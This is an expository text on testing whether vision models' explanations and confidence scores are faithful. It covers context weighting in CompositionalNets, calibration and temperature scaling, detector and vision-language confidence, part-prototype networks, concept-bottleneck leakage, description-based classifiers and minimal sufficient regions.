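Neural networks don't usually have a separate process for context that researchers could block. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, built a network that has one. They started from the CompositionalNet, an existing design that treats each visible part of an object as evidence for what the object is and where its centre lies. The original network didn't distinguish an object from its background. Aeroplanes often have blue sky around them, so it learned to treat blue sky as part of an aeroplane.

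To separate the two, Wang and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around objects in the training pictures. They collected image features from outside the boxes, grouped similar ones together, and treated anything that closely resembled these groups as context. The network then learned one model of the object and another of its context. At each position in the picture, it mixes them:

P(feature) = ω × P(feature | context) + (1 − ω) × P(feature | object)

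The researchers set the weight ω before each test. A value of 0.5 gives the original network, and 0 removes the context model altogether.

Suppose a patch of empty sky has a likelihood of 0.8 under the aeroplane's context model and 0.1 under its object model. The mixture is 0.45 when ω is 0.5, 0.24 when ω is 0.2, and 0.1 when ω is 0. With the original setting, empty sky therefore counts quite strongly as evidence of an aeroplane. This matters most when something blocks the view. A car behind a fence gets a low score, so the program needs a low threshold to find it, and at that threshold it may mistake a patch of sky for an aeroplane.

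Wang and colleagues trained the network on unobstructed objects, then tested it on pictures of six classes of vehicle with people, animals and plants pasted on. They separately varied how much of the vehicle and how much of its surroundings the pasted objects covered. A detection counted as correct if the program's most confident box had the right class and overlapped the true box enough. The table gives the percentage of correct detections.

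| Test pictures | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.2 | ω = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 91.7 | 92.6 | 94.0 |
| 60–80% of vehicle and 0–20% of surroundings covered | 61.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| 60–80% of vehicle and 40–60% of surroundings covered | 59.8 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| Average over all levels | 76.6 | 81.3 | 81.4 |

On these pictures, the network did much better with less context, but removing the last of it made little difference. In photographs with natural obstructions, adding a little context (ω at 0.2) lowered the network's score from 91.8% to 88.7% for the least obstructed vehicles but raised it from 54.4% to 59.6% for the most obstructed. Context may help more in these photographs because a real obstruction, unlike a pasted zebra, belongs to the scene.

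These results are from 2020, and the best weight for this network may not suit others. But like the And-Or graph experiments, they show that the value of a source of evidence depends on the image. They also show that its weight matters, because the same background can help at a weight of 0.2 and hurt at 0.5.

The dial also lets an experimenter test an explanation of the program's output for a single picture. If the program reports an aeroplane and cites the sky, the experimenter can set ω to 0 and run the same picture again. If the label disappears, the context was necessary for it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, lowering ω from 0.5 to 0.2 gave a better location for a partly hidden aeroplane, so context had been affecting the position of the box as well as the label. Training each process separately, as Yang and colleagues did, can't show what a source contributed in a particular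 case, because it measures what the source could do alone.

### Covered parts and missing parts

CompositionalNets are designed to avoid treating a covered part as a missing one. At each position, the network compares how well the features fit the object with how well they fit an "occluder", a general model of things that might be in the way. The occluder model comes from random pictures that contain none of the objects of interest.

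Suppose that four visible patches of a car each multiply the odds of a car by 3, while two patches covered by a bush each multiply them by 1/20. Together, the six patches multiply the odds by 81/400, or about 0.2, even though two-thirds of the car is visible. If the network attributes the two covered patches to an occluder and gives them a factor of about 1, the odds are instead multiplied by about 81. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) credits the networks' robustness to their ability to roughly locate the occluder and then concentrate on the parts that are still visible.

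An explanation needs to distinguish "the desk is hiding the legs" from "there are no legs". A program without an occluder model may be unable to tell them apart, so a grey box over the torso can count as evidence that no person is present.

### Changing the picture instead of the model

An ordinary network has no ω, so the experimenter has to alter the picture. Wang and colleagues' pictures with pasted objects provide such a test for Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector that first proposes boxes and then classifies their contents. With 60–80% of the vehicle covered, the detector's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 27.0% as the pasted objects covered more of the surroundings. The visible amount of the vehicle stayed roughly the same, so Faster R-CNN seems to have relied heavily on the background.

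But accuracy also fell for the network with ω at 0, from 72.0% to 66.8%, and that network has no context model. With ω at 0.5, accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%. Wang and colleagues take these falls as confirmation that context is valuable, which is hard to reconcile with the larger fall in the network that ignores context. The pasted objects probably reduce accuracy in other ways. They may disturb the features near the edge of the vehicle, or make it harder to find the corners of the box, which often lie on the background.

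Wang and colleagues attribute part of Faster R-CNN's failure to its first stage, which they think proposes worse boxes when pasted objects fill the surroundings. But when they kept that stage and replaced the classifier with a CompositionalNet, accuracy was 46.2% with the surroundings mostly clear and 46.9% with them most heavily covered (at ω = 0.5). This suggests that nearly all of the 19-point fall came from the original classifier. It is still unclear whether that classifier did worse because the background was hidden or because the animals were there.

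Some of the detector's original failure probably came from never having seen pictures with parts covered. Training Faster R-CNN on pictures with pieces cut out raised its accuracy on the most heavily covered pictures from 27.0% to 37.5%. The same training raised its accuracy on the most obstructed real photographs from 24.6% to 33.3%, and training on pictures with objects pasted over them raised it to 45.6%. The extra training may also have changed which evidence the detector used. An experimenter who covers the background and sees the label change could easily mistake the effect of unfamiliarity for reliance on context.

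Replacing the background is better than covering it, provided that the experiment has a control. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of aeroplanes in the original photographs, but only 70% when the experimenter cuts them out and pastes them onto streets. Rough edges or odd lighting may cause some of the drop, so the experimenter also pastes the aeroplanes onto different pictures of sky. If the detector then recognises 84%, pasting accounts for 6 points of the drop and the change from sky to street for the other 14. Testing the detector on sky with no aeroplane in it is also useful. If it still outputs "aeroplane", the background alone was sufficient for the label, which a swap can't establish.

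Vision-language models need a further control because the user's question is also part of the input. A model might answer "a chair" to "What is the person behind the desk sitting on?" because it detected a chair, because the person's posture suggests one, or because the question implies that the person is sitting on something. An experimenter could ask the same question about a picture with a visible chair, the same picture with the chair edited out, and a blank picture. If the model answers "a chair" even for the blank picture, the wording alone was enough. If it does so only for the first two, the posture or something else in the scene was enough without the chair. The experimenter should also try "Is there a chair?" and "Is there a stool?", since a model that answers yes to both may be following the wording of the question. A contextual explanation such as "because the person is sitting"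 would sound equally reasonable in all of these cases.

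## Tests of whether a confidence score can be believed

In Akula and colleagues' example, the direct-score answer is that sitting has the highest score, which only restates the classifier's rule for choosing a label. The scores themselves also show the margin, and 0.84 for sitting against 0.11 for standing is a clearer result than 0.45 against 0.44. A score of 0.84 may also give the chance that the label is right, but only if labels with that score turn out to be right about 84% of the time. To check this, a tester has to compare many scores with the correct answers.

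### From raw outputs to scores

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw number for each class. The softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

Here z_k is the raw output for class k, and K is the number of classes. The table uses invented raw outputs for three actions. Its last column shows the softmax results when those outputs are halved first.

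| Action | Raw output | Score | Score with raw outputs halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 4 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Standing | 2 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Walking | 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The score depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Raw outputs of −6, −8 and −9 would also give sitting a score of 0.84, even if such low numbers meant the picture looked like none of the three actions.

The score also depends on which classes the designer included. If the person is kneeling and "kneeling" is not on the list, sitting may score high because it is the closest option. Adding "kneeling" with a raw output of 5 lowers the score for sitting from 0.84 to 0.26, although the raw output for sitting is still 4. A score of 0.84 therefore means "much more like sitting than standing or walking", which is a weaker claim than "probably sitting".

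### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other score. The most common measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the predictions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

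ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose that a classifier gives 100 pictures a score of 0.9 and gets 72 of them right. The gap is 0.18. It gives another 50 pictures a score of 0.6 and gets 33 right, which is 66%, so the gap is 0.06. The expected calibration error is

(100/150) × 0.18 + (50/150) × 0.06 = 0.14

The classifier is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap so that the two gaps can't cancel. If they could, the error would be only 0.10, because over all 150 pictures the average score is 0.80 and the share correct is 0.70.

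A designer can often reduce the error with temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by the same positive number T before the softmax. The designer picks the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a set of labelled pictures kept out of training. The last column of the table uses a T of 2. The score for sitting drops from 0.84 to 0.63 but still ranks first, because dividing by a positive number never changes the order. The explanation "the score for sitting is highest" therefore stays true, even though a user would infer a much lower chance that the label is correct.

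### Image classifiers, from overconfident to underconfident

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of the time were mostly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a much older 5-layer design. Temperature scaling reduced the larger network's error to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers raised it to 25.5%, because it fitted the pictures used for tuning too closely.

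Guo and colleagues suggest that training causes the poor calibration. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, further training can still improve the objective by raising the network's scores. They don't claim to have proved this, but they found that larger networks were worse calibrated.

Newer networks often give confidence scores that are too low. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, because its scores were too low. The older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

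Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 19 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the older networks' calibration got steadily worse, while the newer networks' calibration got better. The newer networks' scores were too low to begin with, and corruption tends to push scores up relative to accuracy, so the improvement came from one error partly cancelling the other. Temperature scaling tuned on clean photographs removes the initial underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of corruption. At the highest severity, this scaling left the calibration error of EVA, one of the newer networks, 0.034 higher than it was with no correction.

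Recalibration can still help on unfamiliar pictures. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling improved calibration on such pictures when the tuning also used images from outside the classifier's categories. It also found that classifiers adapted from large general-purpose models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

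More relevant training data doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared models for satellite images and found that those first trained on satellite data had a higher average calibration error than general ones for all 15 combinations of corruption type and severity.

### A detector's score mixes several questions

An object detector has to find a chair as well as name it, so it outputs a box with a label and a score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes a common way to compute the score, which is to multiply the probability that the box contains any object by the probability of the class. A score of 0.63 could come from a 0.9 probability that the box contains an object and a 0.7 probability that the object is a chair, or from the reverse, and a user who sees only the score can't tell which.

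Neither factor measures whether the box is in the right place. Testers measure that by intersection over union, the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. In *Acquisition of Localization Confidence for Accurate Object Detection*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2018) found a correlation of only 0.217 between overlap and class score among boxes that overlapped a true box by more than 0.5. This weak correlation caused errors because detectors usually keep the highest-scoring box for an object and delete its neighbours. That step deleted more than half of the boxes with an overlap above 0.9. When they trained a separate output to predict the overlap, its correlation with the true overlap was 0.617.

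*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) found that low scores tend to go with badly placed boxes. This is compatible with the earlier correlation of 0.217, which covers all reasonably good boxes before deletion, because the later result covers only the boxes that remain afterwards.

A detector's calibration error depends on what the tester counts as correct. Suppose 100 detections each have a score of 0.8, and 80 of them have the right class and enough overlap with the true box. One standard measure compares the score with the share correct, so the error is zero. Another compares the score with the share correct multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If that overlap is 0.75, the product is 0.6, and the detector is overconfident by 0.2.

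Missed objects make this worse because they have no score. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, point out that a program can get a very low calibration error by discarding nearly all its detections. They studied a type of detector that outputs hundreds of boxes for each picture. Training rewards the detector for giving one box per object a well-calibrated score and pushing all the other scores towards zero, even for accurate boxes. A box drawn neatly around a person may therefore have a score near zero only because another box already has the high score for that person, and it would be false to explain the low score as the result of weak evidence.

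The test data can be wrong too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 5,000 validation pictures of COCO, a standard test set, and the number of labelled objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487. With the old labels, a tester could count a correct detection of an unlabelled chair as a mistake, which would make the detector look more overconfident than it is.

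Some detectors accept any phrase as a query and score how well each region matches it. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (Soon and Hsieh, 2026) reports that the average score of one such detector, GroundingDINO, was 0.180 for small objects and 0.520 for large ones. With the same picture and the same box, the average also fell from 0.403 for a specific query such as "a dog" to 0.194 for "an object", even though every dog is an object. Adjusting scores by object size reduced the calibration error for small objects from 0.102 to 0.047, but it also moved more false detections up the ranking.

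Moving a detector to new surroundings can undo its calibration. In *Ev-YOLO* (2026), a standard detector trained on one set of street scenes became substantially overconfident on two others, though nobody had recalibrated it first. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review, warns that detectors can become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can differ by class, object size or image region. A single temperature for the whole detector can't correct overconfidence in some predictions and underconfidence in others.

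### Confidence that a model states in words

A vision-language model provides two kinds of confidence score. It can write "I am 90% sure", or a program can read the probabilities the network assigned to each word or word fragment as it generated the answer.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. The photographs were either clean or degraded to imitate bad phone pictures. The model's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In the darkest pictures, only 22% of its answers were right, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

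Ferdous also measured how often a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On clean pictures, this was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for word probabilities, but the model was right on 99% of them, so both figures depend on about one wrong answer. Moderately dark pictures give better evidence, with about eight wrong answers, and the figures were similar, at 0.61 and 0.92. In the darkest pictures, word probabilities were not much use either, at 0.62.

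Temperature scaling raised the calibration error on the darkest pictures from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant number can't add information to it. A simpler reason the error rose is that the temperature was fitted on clean pictures, where a stated confidence of 0.9 was too low for a model that was right 99% of the time. The fitted temperature of 0.5 therefore pushed confidence up, and on dark pictures it was already far too high.

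This result comes from two small models and one type of question, so it may not generalize. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language models disagree about which kind of confidence is better, and shows that the better kind can depend on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers.

Word probabilities and stated percentages differ more clearly in faithfulness. Word probabilities are part of the computation that produced the answer, while a stated percentage is more text that the model generates when asked for one. The percentage may be a good estimate, but it isn't a measurement. Word probabilities can also mislead, because a model that splits its probability between "chair" and "seat" will appear to be uncertain about the object when the uncertainty is only about the word.

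Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand. They replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one, kept everything else the same, and compared the probabilities of each possible confidence rating. The probabilities hardly changed in about 40% of cases, and in 82–90% of cases for a version of the model trained further to improve its calibration. As they hid more of the written reasoning from the model, its confidence fell slightly, then rose again when they hid all of it.

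The model still had the picture and the question in these tests, so it could have based its confidence on them and ignored its own text. Stated confidence may therefore not be arbitrary, but the results show that a user shouldn't treat "90% sure" as a judgment of the reasoning printed above it.

### One score, different evidence

Calibration is a property of many predictions together. The classifier got 72 of the 100 pictures with a score of 0.9 right, so a designer could replace 0.9 with 0.72 to close the gap in that bin. But perhaps the classifier was right on all 50 pictures of people close to the camera and on only 22 of the 50 pictures of people far away. Then 0.72 is too low for the close people and much too high for the distant ones. A tester could check the two groups separately, but the person at the reception desk is also badly lit, partly hidden and wearing a coat, and the classifier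 may have a different record on each of those groups.

Even a score that is right for all these groups doesn't show what evidence the classifier used. Two classifiers could both give the person at the desk a score of 0.72 and both be right on 72% of such pictures, even though one uses the pose of the torso and arms and the other uses the desk. A calibration test on these pictures would give the same result for both, and "the score for sitting is 0.72" would be a faithful answer for either. If the receptionists stood up, the classifier that uses the desk would still label them as sitting. A new calibration test would show that its scores were too high, but to trace the error to the desk, an experimenter would have to change the desk and leave the person alone.

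## Tests of whether the cited parts produced the output

Calibration tests can't distinguish a classifier that uses a person's pose from one that uses the desk. Some designers have tried to avoid this problem by building networks that must compute their labels from parts, so that an explanation can list the parts used to compute the label. A part-prototype network compares patches of the picture with patches of its training pictures. A concept bottleneck model predicts named attributes, such as wing colour, and computes the label from those. Classification by description matches the picture against phrases such as "has a red beak". Researchers introduced all three between 2018 and 2023, and the best-known criticisms are nearly as old. Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to repair the designs or test them better.

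In each design the last step is simple arithmetic, so the listed items do add up to the score. But *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that this is true of any network that ends in a weighted sum, as most classifiers do. The sum would be exact even if the network computed a number from the desk and its designer called that number "torso". Tests therefore need to check whether the number called "torso" depends on the torso.

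### Patches that look like other patches

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known part-prototype network, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. Ordinary image layers turn the picture into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of a few hundred numbers for each cell. The network also has ten prototypes per species, each of which is another list of the same length. For every prototype, it finds the cell whose list is closest and computes

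similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

Here d is the distance between the two lists, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A d² of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a d² of 1 gives about 0.7. The score for a species is a weighted sum of all the similarities. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

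The training pictures are labelled only by species, with no labels for parts such as the head. Training pulls the patches of each picture towards prototypes of the right species and pushes them away from prototypes of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the numbers of the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species. The network can therefore display each prototype as a piece of a photograph, and an explanation pairs a patch of the picture being classified with the prototype it resembles. Chen and colleagues say their explanations are "actually used during classification", unlike those that another program creates afterwards.

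That is true of the numbers. It is also true of the pictures only if patches with similar numbers look similar to a person and the numbers for a patch come from that patch. Later researchers tested both assumptions.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the first with an experiment they called "Head on Stomach". They took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for a person to notice, calculated to move a prototype's best match to a different place. In one example, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the real head had received. The label was still correct, but the explanation no longer made sense. They then tried to move the best matches of the five strongest prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and moved at least one in 99.5% of the photographs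 for one network and 93.0% for another.

One objection is that carefully designed noise can fool almost any neural network, and ordinary photographs don't contain such noise. Hoffmann and colleagues agree that this result is not very surprising. They also found that training on noisy pictures cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a loss few designers would accept.

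In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, they compressed the training pictures of half the species as low-quality JPEG files. This could easily happen by accident if pictures came from different websites. One of the resulting networks classified 80.2% of test pictures correctly when those of the same species were compressed, but only 44.8% when none were. The network was evidently using traces of the compression to recognise species. Its explanations still showed matching pieces of birds, so a user would have had no reason to suspect the file format.

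Compressing training pictures at random made the similarities much steadier, though not completely steady, and had little effect on accuracy. The same type of network then classified 76.3% of uncompressed pictures correctly, about as many as when Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on clean pictures alone, and a larger network lost about two points. But a designer would only think of this remedy after suspecting compression, and the explanations don't help with that.

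### Boxes drawn in the wrong place

To show a user which patch matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture and draws a box around the highest values. But each layer of the network mixes information from neighbouring positions, so by the last layer a cell may depend on the entire picture. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, note that ProtoPNet's code calculates how far this dependence extends but never uses the result.

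Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the effect by changing pixels only outside the box. The prototype's similarity fell by 23.7% on average, though it would have stayed the same if all the evidence were inside the box. The network's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. They calculated the changes to do as much damage as possible, so the figures probably exaggerate how much the outside matters in a typical picture.

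In their repair, the network processes each training picture twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and training penalizes any difference between the two sets of similarities. They also covered random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. With both changes, the fall in similarity shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, and accuracy before the attack stayed at 76.5%. The random rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%, without the second pass, which makes training about 40% slower. The repair worked less well on ProtoPool, a related design, where the fall shrank only from 11.2% to 8.4%.

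Xu-Darme and colleagues changed how the explanation is drawn without changing the network. They used methods that trace a similarity back through the layers to the pixels that affected it most. To compare these with the original boxes, they deleted the highlighted pixels, up to 2% of the picture, and measured how much the similarity changed. The traced pixels were more faithful. In one example, the network appears to compare tree branches in the original explanation, but the traced version shows that the bird also contributed. A user who saw only the original would have concluded, mostly wrongly, that the network relied on the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which imprecise patches hid a real dependence on something irrelevant to the task, like a watermark.

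### Birds with removable parts

With real photographs, nobody knows in advance how much each part of a bird should matter to the network's output. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) solved this in *FunnyBirds* by using computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They can redraw any picture with a part missing and measure how far the network's score for the species drops. They also included birds with missing parts in the training pictures, so that such birds would not be new to the network.

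One test compares the explanation's ranking of the parts by importance with their ranking by measured drop in score. Suppose the explanation's order is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and the measured order is wings, beak, eyes, tail, feet. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones, is 0.6. Hesse and colleagues convert this to a scale from 0 to 1, so the explanation gets 0.8. An explanation with a random order would average 0.5.

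Other tests check whether the network's label stays the same when only the cited parts remain, whether it changes when those parts are removed, and whether the explanation leaves out parts that don't matter. The table compares ProtoPNet with Integrated Gradients, a heatmap method applied here to an ordinary network, and with BagNet, a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the scores. Higher is better in every column.

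| Explanation | Label kept with cited parts only | Label changed without cited parts | Unimportant parts left out | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| BagNet | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |

ProtoPNet did well in the first two columns, but it cited many parts that made no difference, and an explanation that cites nearly everything will pass those two tests easily. Its 0.24 for order is equivalent to an average correlation of −0.52, which means the parts its explanations ranked highest tended to matter less than those ranked lower.

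Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of the matched patches. Only 51% touched the same part of the bird as their prototype did, 26.3% touched none of the five parts, and 18.5% contained four or five of them. "This beak looks like that beak" was therefore unlikely to describe what the network had found. But removing objects from the background had almost no effect on the network's scores, so patches that missed the bird's parts didn't mean that it was relying on those objects. This fits Xu-Darme and colleagues' complaint about false accusations.

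To get an order of importance from ProtoPNet's explanations, Hesse and colleagues credited each similarity to whatever parts lay inside the original box. The 0.24 may therefore be partly due to the box rather than to the network's use of prototypes. They warn that comparisons between different kinds of explanation are not completely fair. Their test of order also assumes that each part has its own importance, which may not be true for a network that responds to combinations of parts. The test images show cartoon birds, though the results agree with those on photographs.

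BagNet's good results suggest that it helps to stop information from moving between patches. The network in *Keeping Parts Honest* does something similar for parts in a vision transformer, a newer type of network that normally mixes information across the whole picture. Its designers tested it by replacing one part with the same part from a picture of another class. If the head's contribution depends on the head, for example, replacing the head should change that contribution and no other. On datasets of closely similar classes, the new part pointed to the original class in at most 0.5% of cases and to the donor's class in 57% to 80%. The contributions of the other parts changed by at most 0.044.

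This test is much stricter than checking that the contributions add up, and it addresses the criticism about misplaced evidence more directly than drawing a better box does. However, in between a fifth and two-fifths of cases, the new part still pointed to some third class. The designers also ran the tests themselves, and *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, reports that people did not yet consider these models a valuable alternative to explaining an ordinary classifier afterwards. Independent tests of the repairs would therefore be welcome.

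### Attributes that carry more than their names

Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020. One part of the model predicts attributes from the picture, such as "yellow belly: 0.9", and another part computes the label from the attributes alone. An explanation lists the attributes that counted most. Unlike with a heatmap, a user who sees that an attribute is wrong can correct it, and the model will recompute the label.

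A prediction of 0.9 for "yellow belly" can contain more information than the words "yellow belly". Suppose a model has to separate two equally common species that both always have yellow bellies, and the belly is the only attribute on its list. If the model reported only whether the belly is yellow, it would be right half the time. But if training leads it to predict 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other, the second part of the model can label every bird correctly. "Because it has a yellow belly" is then true of each bird but doesn't explain its label, which depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

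Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a common measure, concept-task leakage:

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))

I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and H is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the picture. In the example, the true belly colour reveals 0 bits about the label, the prediction reveals 1 bit and the uncertainty is 1 bit, so leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure, inter-concept leakage, tests whether two predicted concepts reveal more about each other than the true concepts do.

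*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how far the model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts, which would be 50 percentage points here. Leakage can also make corrections backfire. If a user changed both 0.9 and 0.8 to 1, the attribute would be more accurate, but the model would be reduced to guessing.

One fix is to round the predictions. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" models from 2022 that pass on only a yes or no for each concept. In the example, both bellies then become "yes", which stops the leak. A model could still encode the species by wrongly outputting "no" for one of them, but a tester would notice this as an error in the attribute. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may influence each other and the label, and reports that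 this reduced leakage.

Leakage seems useful for accuracy when the list of concepts can't distinguish two species, because a model without leakage can't distinguish them either. But this doesn't support the explanation, which still names the belly. The fault seems to be in the list, and adding a concept that does separate the species, such as the shape of the tail, would improve both accuracy and the explanation.

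Low leakage doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found concept-task leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more elaborate ones, and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The paper trained each design only once for this comparison, so the smaller differences may be chance. The energy-based model's leakage was so low because it predicted the label from the picture and not from its concepts. Those concepts contained almost no hidden information about the label, but they also did nothing to produce it, so an explanation that listed them would still be unfaithful.

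*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such routes around the concepts as a possible source of leakage in their own right. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* makes an exception for them when it measures surplus accuracy, because a model with a side route can legitimately do better than its concepts allow. Whether or not these routes count as leakage, a user who wants to know why the bird got its label mainly needs to know whether changing the concepts would change the label.

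*In Defense of Information Leakage* describes a 2021 finding that a model can predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's own features. If every bird in the training pictures with a yellow belly also has an orange beak, the model can predict the belly from the beak, and ordinary test pictures won't reveal the difference. Similarly, at the reception desk, a model might predict "bent knees" from the desk that hides them. An experimenter could check whether the model uses the belly by recolouring it and leaving the beak alone. Rounding wouldn't help, because the concept contains only the information it should, even though the model took that information from the wrong region.

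### Descriptions and random words

Concept bottleneck models usually need people to label the attributes in thousands of pictures. Menon and Vondrick's classification by description, published in 2023, avoids this by using a model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. A language model first writes several descriptive phrases for each class. The program attaches each phrase to the class name, as in "a cardinal, which has a red beak", measures how well the picture matches every sentence, and averages:

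score of class = (sum of its phrases' similarities to the picture) / (number of its phrases)

The classifier picks the class whose phrases have the highest average similarity, and the explanation lists those phrases with their similarities. This requires no new training, and a designer can add a class by writing phrases for it.

In the same year, Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, and the classifier was about as accurate as before. So although classifying by description was more accurate than using class names alone, this was not good evidence that the classifier had used the descriptions. Averaging over many slightly different sentences may help in itself, even if the differences are nonsense.

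In an invented example, a picture of a cardinal has similarities of 0.31 and 0.29 to two sentences about cardinals, and of 0.26 and 0.24 to two about sparrows. The averages are 0.30 and 0.25. If gibberish replaces the descriptions but the bird names remain, the averages are 0.28 and 0.23. The label and the gap of 0.05 stay the same because the gap comes from the words "cardinal" and "sparrow". An explanation that quotes "has a red beak: 0.31" would therefore attribute the effect of the name to the beak.

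Defenders can reply that Roth and colleagues' result is about accuracy over many pictures. Descriptions could still decide the label for some of them, just as context can matter greatly for a few pictures while hardly changing the average. The result also doesn't apply to a classifier that leaves the class names out of its sentences. But anyone who wants to cite the descriptions now has to show that they mattered. A simple check would keep the names and swap the descriptions, so that the sparrow "has a red beak". If the label and the gap stay the same, the description did not affect the output for that picture.

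This check covers only the words. The similarity is computed from the whole picture, so a red bird with a grey beak might match "has a red beak" quite well. To test that, an experimenter would also have to recolour the beak, as with the belly in a concept bottleneck model.

### Several regions that would each be enough

So far, a faithful explanation has been one that cites the right part, but many pictures may have more than one right part. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) searched for small regions that were each sufficient for the label, in the same sense as in the reception desk example. They used VGGNet, a standard network at the time, and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet.

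They divided each photograph into 49 patches and blacked out all but a few. The visible patches counted as a "minimal sufficient explanation" if the network's confidence in its original label was at least 90% of its confidence for the whole photograph, and if removing any one of them took it below that level. There are too many combinations of patches to try them all, so the search started from the patches that a heatmap rated highest, added others one at a time, and kept up to 15 of the most promising combinations at each step.

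For about 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. Choosing patches directly from a heatmap made by either Grad-CAM or I-GOS found one for only about 50%, so heatmaps often miss small regions that are sufficient.

It is unclear how many photographs have more than one separate region. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions with no patch in common, and say that the most common number was two. But in their breakdown of the same search, 79% of photographs have one region, 15% have two, 2% have three and 1% have four, which would make the average about 1.2 and the most common number one. If the breakdown is right, about a fifth of the photographs have more than one separate region; if the other figures are right, perhaps more than half do. The search can also miss regions, so the true share may be higher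 than either estimate.

When Shitole and colleagues blurred the patches instead of blacking them out, small regions were sufficient for even more photographs. They suggest that the sharp edges of the black squares had lowered the network's confidence.

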